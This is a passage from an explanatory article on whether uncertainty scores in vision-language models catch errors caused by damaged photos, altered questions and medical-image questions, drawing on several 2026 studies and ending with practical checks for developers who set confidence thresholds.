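The main analysis covered 1,902 settings, each combining one model, one score, one edit and one type of question. HCC was significantly above zero in 693 of them (36%) and significantly below zero in 115. If the scores were unrelated to new errors, about 48 settings would be significantly positive by chance. The link is therefore real, but it doesn't appear in most settings. The share of positive settings ranged from 24% for solarization to 46% for cutout. Only two of the ten edits (typos and shuffled words) changed the question rather than the image, so the totals mostly reflect damaged images.

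In 597 settings, fewer than ten answers became wrong. A correlation based on so few errors is very imprecise, so a non-significant result in these settings is weak evidence that the score misses errors.

### The user has only the damaged photo

AUROC gives a clearer picture because it doesn't require a significance test for each setting. Wang and colleagues took the items that a model answered correctly before the edit. For each score, they measured how well its change and its value after the edit each separated the items that turned wrong from those that stayed right. The table gives medians over settings.

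| Score | AUROC, change in score | AUROC, score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| DegMat | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| LUQ | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| PMI, library version | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| All settings | 0.60 | 0.69 |

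The second column matters more to a user. Someone who photographs a tin in a dim kitchen has no clean version of the photo to compare it with, so the application can't calculate a change in score and has to decide from the score of that one photo.

The uncertainty score after the edit probably predicts which answers turn wrong better than the change in score does, because it also reflects how hard the item was to begin with. On a question the model was barely sure of, uncertainty might rise from 0.9 to 1.0 and the answer turn wrong, while on an easy one it rises from 0 to 0.3 and the answer stays right. Only the final score correctly ranks the first question as the more likely error. Subtracting one noisy score from another also adds noise.

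Still, an AUROC of 0.69 offers little protection. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags a fifth of the right answers would catch only about 44% of the new errors. With an AUROC of 0.60, it would catch about 31%.

PMI looks useless in the table mainly because the library's version is faulty. Wang and colleagues had the correct version for three models, where its AUROC was 0.68 for the change in score and 0.71 for the score after the edit.

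Cut-off answers caused much of the apparent success on Gemini 3.8 Flash. They were involved in 775 of its 969 new errors (80%), and without them the AUROC for the change in score fell from 0.66 to 0.50, which is chance. The sampled answers may have varied because they stopped at different points, not because the model was uncertain about the image. Results for the other two Gemini models hardly changed when Wang and colleagues left out the cut-off answers.

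How the researchers marked answers also affects the results. When they counted only answers that stated a wrong number, attribute or yes/no, 522 of 1,837 settings (28%) were significantly positive. They haven't checked their marking program against human judgments.

### Medical questions with the right answer removed

In medicine, an unreliable threshold could mean that a clinician never reviews a wrong answer. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, tested eight uncertainty estimators on twelve vision-language models, two of them built for medicine. They used 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, 210 for each of eight image types, such as MRI scans and X-rays.

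The estimators worked best on the types of image where the model was already most accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, answered 69.3% of MRI questions correctly, but only 34.2% of endoscopy questions and 32.3% of histopathology questions (microscope images of tissue). On endoscopy and histopathology, no estimator clearly exceeded an AUROC of 0.60 at separating right from wrong answers. Estimator performance differed more between MRI and histopathology than it did overall between the best and worst estimators.

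This pattern didn't hold for every model. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of at least 0.7 in 43 of 96 combinations of model and estimator, but the correlation was negative in a few, and each correlation was calculated across only eight kinds of image. The models' overall accuracy was also low, between 34% and 47%. If estimators improve as models become more accurate, newer models may get more useful scores.

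Fazla and colleagues then changed the answer options in two ways. In one version, they added "None of the options is correct" and kept the right answer, which lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the other, they replaced the right answer with that option, so "none" became correct. Accuracy fell by 12.3 to 32.7 points, while average uncertainty rose little or fell. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy dropped from 42.2% to 9.5%, and its semantic entropy fell by 1.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was a partial exception, because its semantic entropy rose by about 10 points as its accuracy fell by 15.6.

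However, uncertainty on the original question helped to predict which correct answers would turn wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best AUROC was 0.80 when "none" was an extra option and 0.65 when it replaced the right answer. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the figures were 0.77 and 0.63. The best predictor was usually the probability of the chosen option's letter, which takes a single run of the model. As in the CLEVR results, the score seems to be a better indicator of how easily an answer can turn wrong than of whether a particular change has made it wrong.

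Fazla and colleagues conclude that uncertainty can help identify fragile answers but can't yet reliably predict whether an individual answer will flip. They also reject using it as a safeguard where models do badly.

For modality bias, the study mainly limits what we can conclude from the good results for text. Its edits changed only the wording of the options, and the estimators mostly missed the resulting errors. An estimator that detects garbled questions on VizWiz may therefore still miss other problems in the text. The study didn't test poor image quality, so it doesn't show whether that would have been harder or easier to detect.

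### A score from outside the model

*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for both inputs. In visual grounding, a model finds the object that an instruction refers to, such as the hairspray on a crowded shelf. The paper's estimator looks up similar cases in a labelled dataset and checks how often the model was right on them, rather than using the model's own confidence. Epistemic uncertainty is high when similar cases are scarce, and aleatoric uncertainty is high when they are plentiful but the model was often wrong.

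Each past case counts according to its distance from the new one in wording, in how text and image match, and in appearance:

weight = exp(−10 d_text) × exp(−10 d_match) × exp(−10 d_image)

Increasing either the image distance or the text distance by 0.1 multiplies a case's weight by 0.37. An unfamiliar picture or unfamiliar wording can therefore reduce the available evidence and raise the epistemic uncertainty.

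Zhang and colleagues added noise or black patches to the images, and typos or unusual phrasing to the text. Epistemic uncertainty rose as each of these four changes got stronger, which is evidence that uncertainty estimates can reflect both inputs. The method also works on closed models.

The test has important limits. The researchers kept the model's predictions from the clean inputs and added noise only when they calculated the uncertainty, so they couldn't check whether uncertainty rises when noise makes the model choose the wrong object. They also used only 10% of the test data and didn't make the image and text changes equally severe. The unusual phrasings were supposed to keep the same meaning, so part of the rise in uncertainty may come from unfamiliar wording rather than a harder question.

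The same work shows how a system can choose between actions by comparing their expected scores. The robot's planner gains 5 points for grasping the target, loses 5 for grasping the wrong object and loses 2 for asking a question. If an object has probability p of being the target, grasping it at once is worth 10p − 5 on average. Asking first and grasping only after a "yes" is worth 5p − 2, ignoring later steps and assuming that the user answers correctly. Asking is therefore better when p is below 0.6. This rule is reliable only if objects given a probability of 0.6 turn out to be the target 60% of the time. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that, so Zhang and colleagues calibrated their probabilities on labelled data.

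In 70 trials with a real robot, a system that used explicit uncertainty estimates did better than versions in which GPT-5.1 chose the actions without them. The robot could ask the user about unclear instructions or move an obstacle aside to reveal hidden objects. The trials did not compare these two kinds of problem.

### Checks before relying on a threshold

To look for the problem in the invented example, a developer can collect wrong answers from real use and have people label each one as a photo problem, a question problem, a mismatch between the two or none of these. The developer then calculates the share of each group that passes the threshold. The labels are needed only for testing. A pass rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 errors per source, and about 19 with 25.

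Another useful check is to rank the same answers by word count. If length separates right from wrong answers as well as the uncertainty score does, the score may add little. On VizWiz, length alone detected unclear inputs better than semantic entropy in 8 of 24 combinations of model and source. Refusals need to be counted separately because they warn the user whatever their score.

Checking image quality before a photo reaches the model can catch photos that a confidence threshold would miss. Ferdous recommends this check because severe low light made a small model's accuracy collapse while its confidence barely changed. The quality cutoff should depend on the model. When Wang and colleagues darkened CLEVR images to a fifth of their brightness, 17.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to questions about whether an object exists changed from right to wrong, compared with 0.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.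 The check won't catch a sharp photo that leaves out the label.

Developers should also set the threshold on the model they will use, with the same prompt, sampling settings and output limit. In a separate run on CLEVR, the HCC of mean token entropy was significantly positive in 33 of 96 settings on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and negative in two. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was positive in 23 and negative in 20, so a rising score was almost as likely to give the wrong signal as the right one. The application should also log unfinished answers. Under the strongest pixelation, up to 73% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers were incomplete, and 7% of these were correct, compared with 43% of complete answers.

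The test data need to include bad photos and unclear questions. Ferdous adjusted a model's confidence using only clean photos. This reduced the model's calibration error under most conditions but increased it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light.
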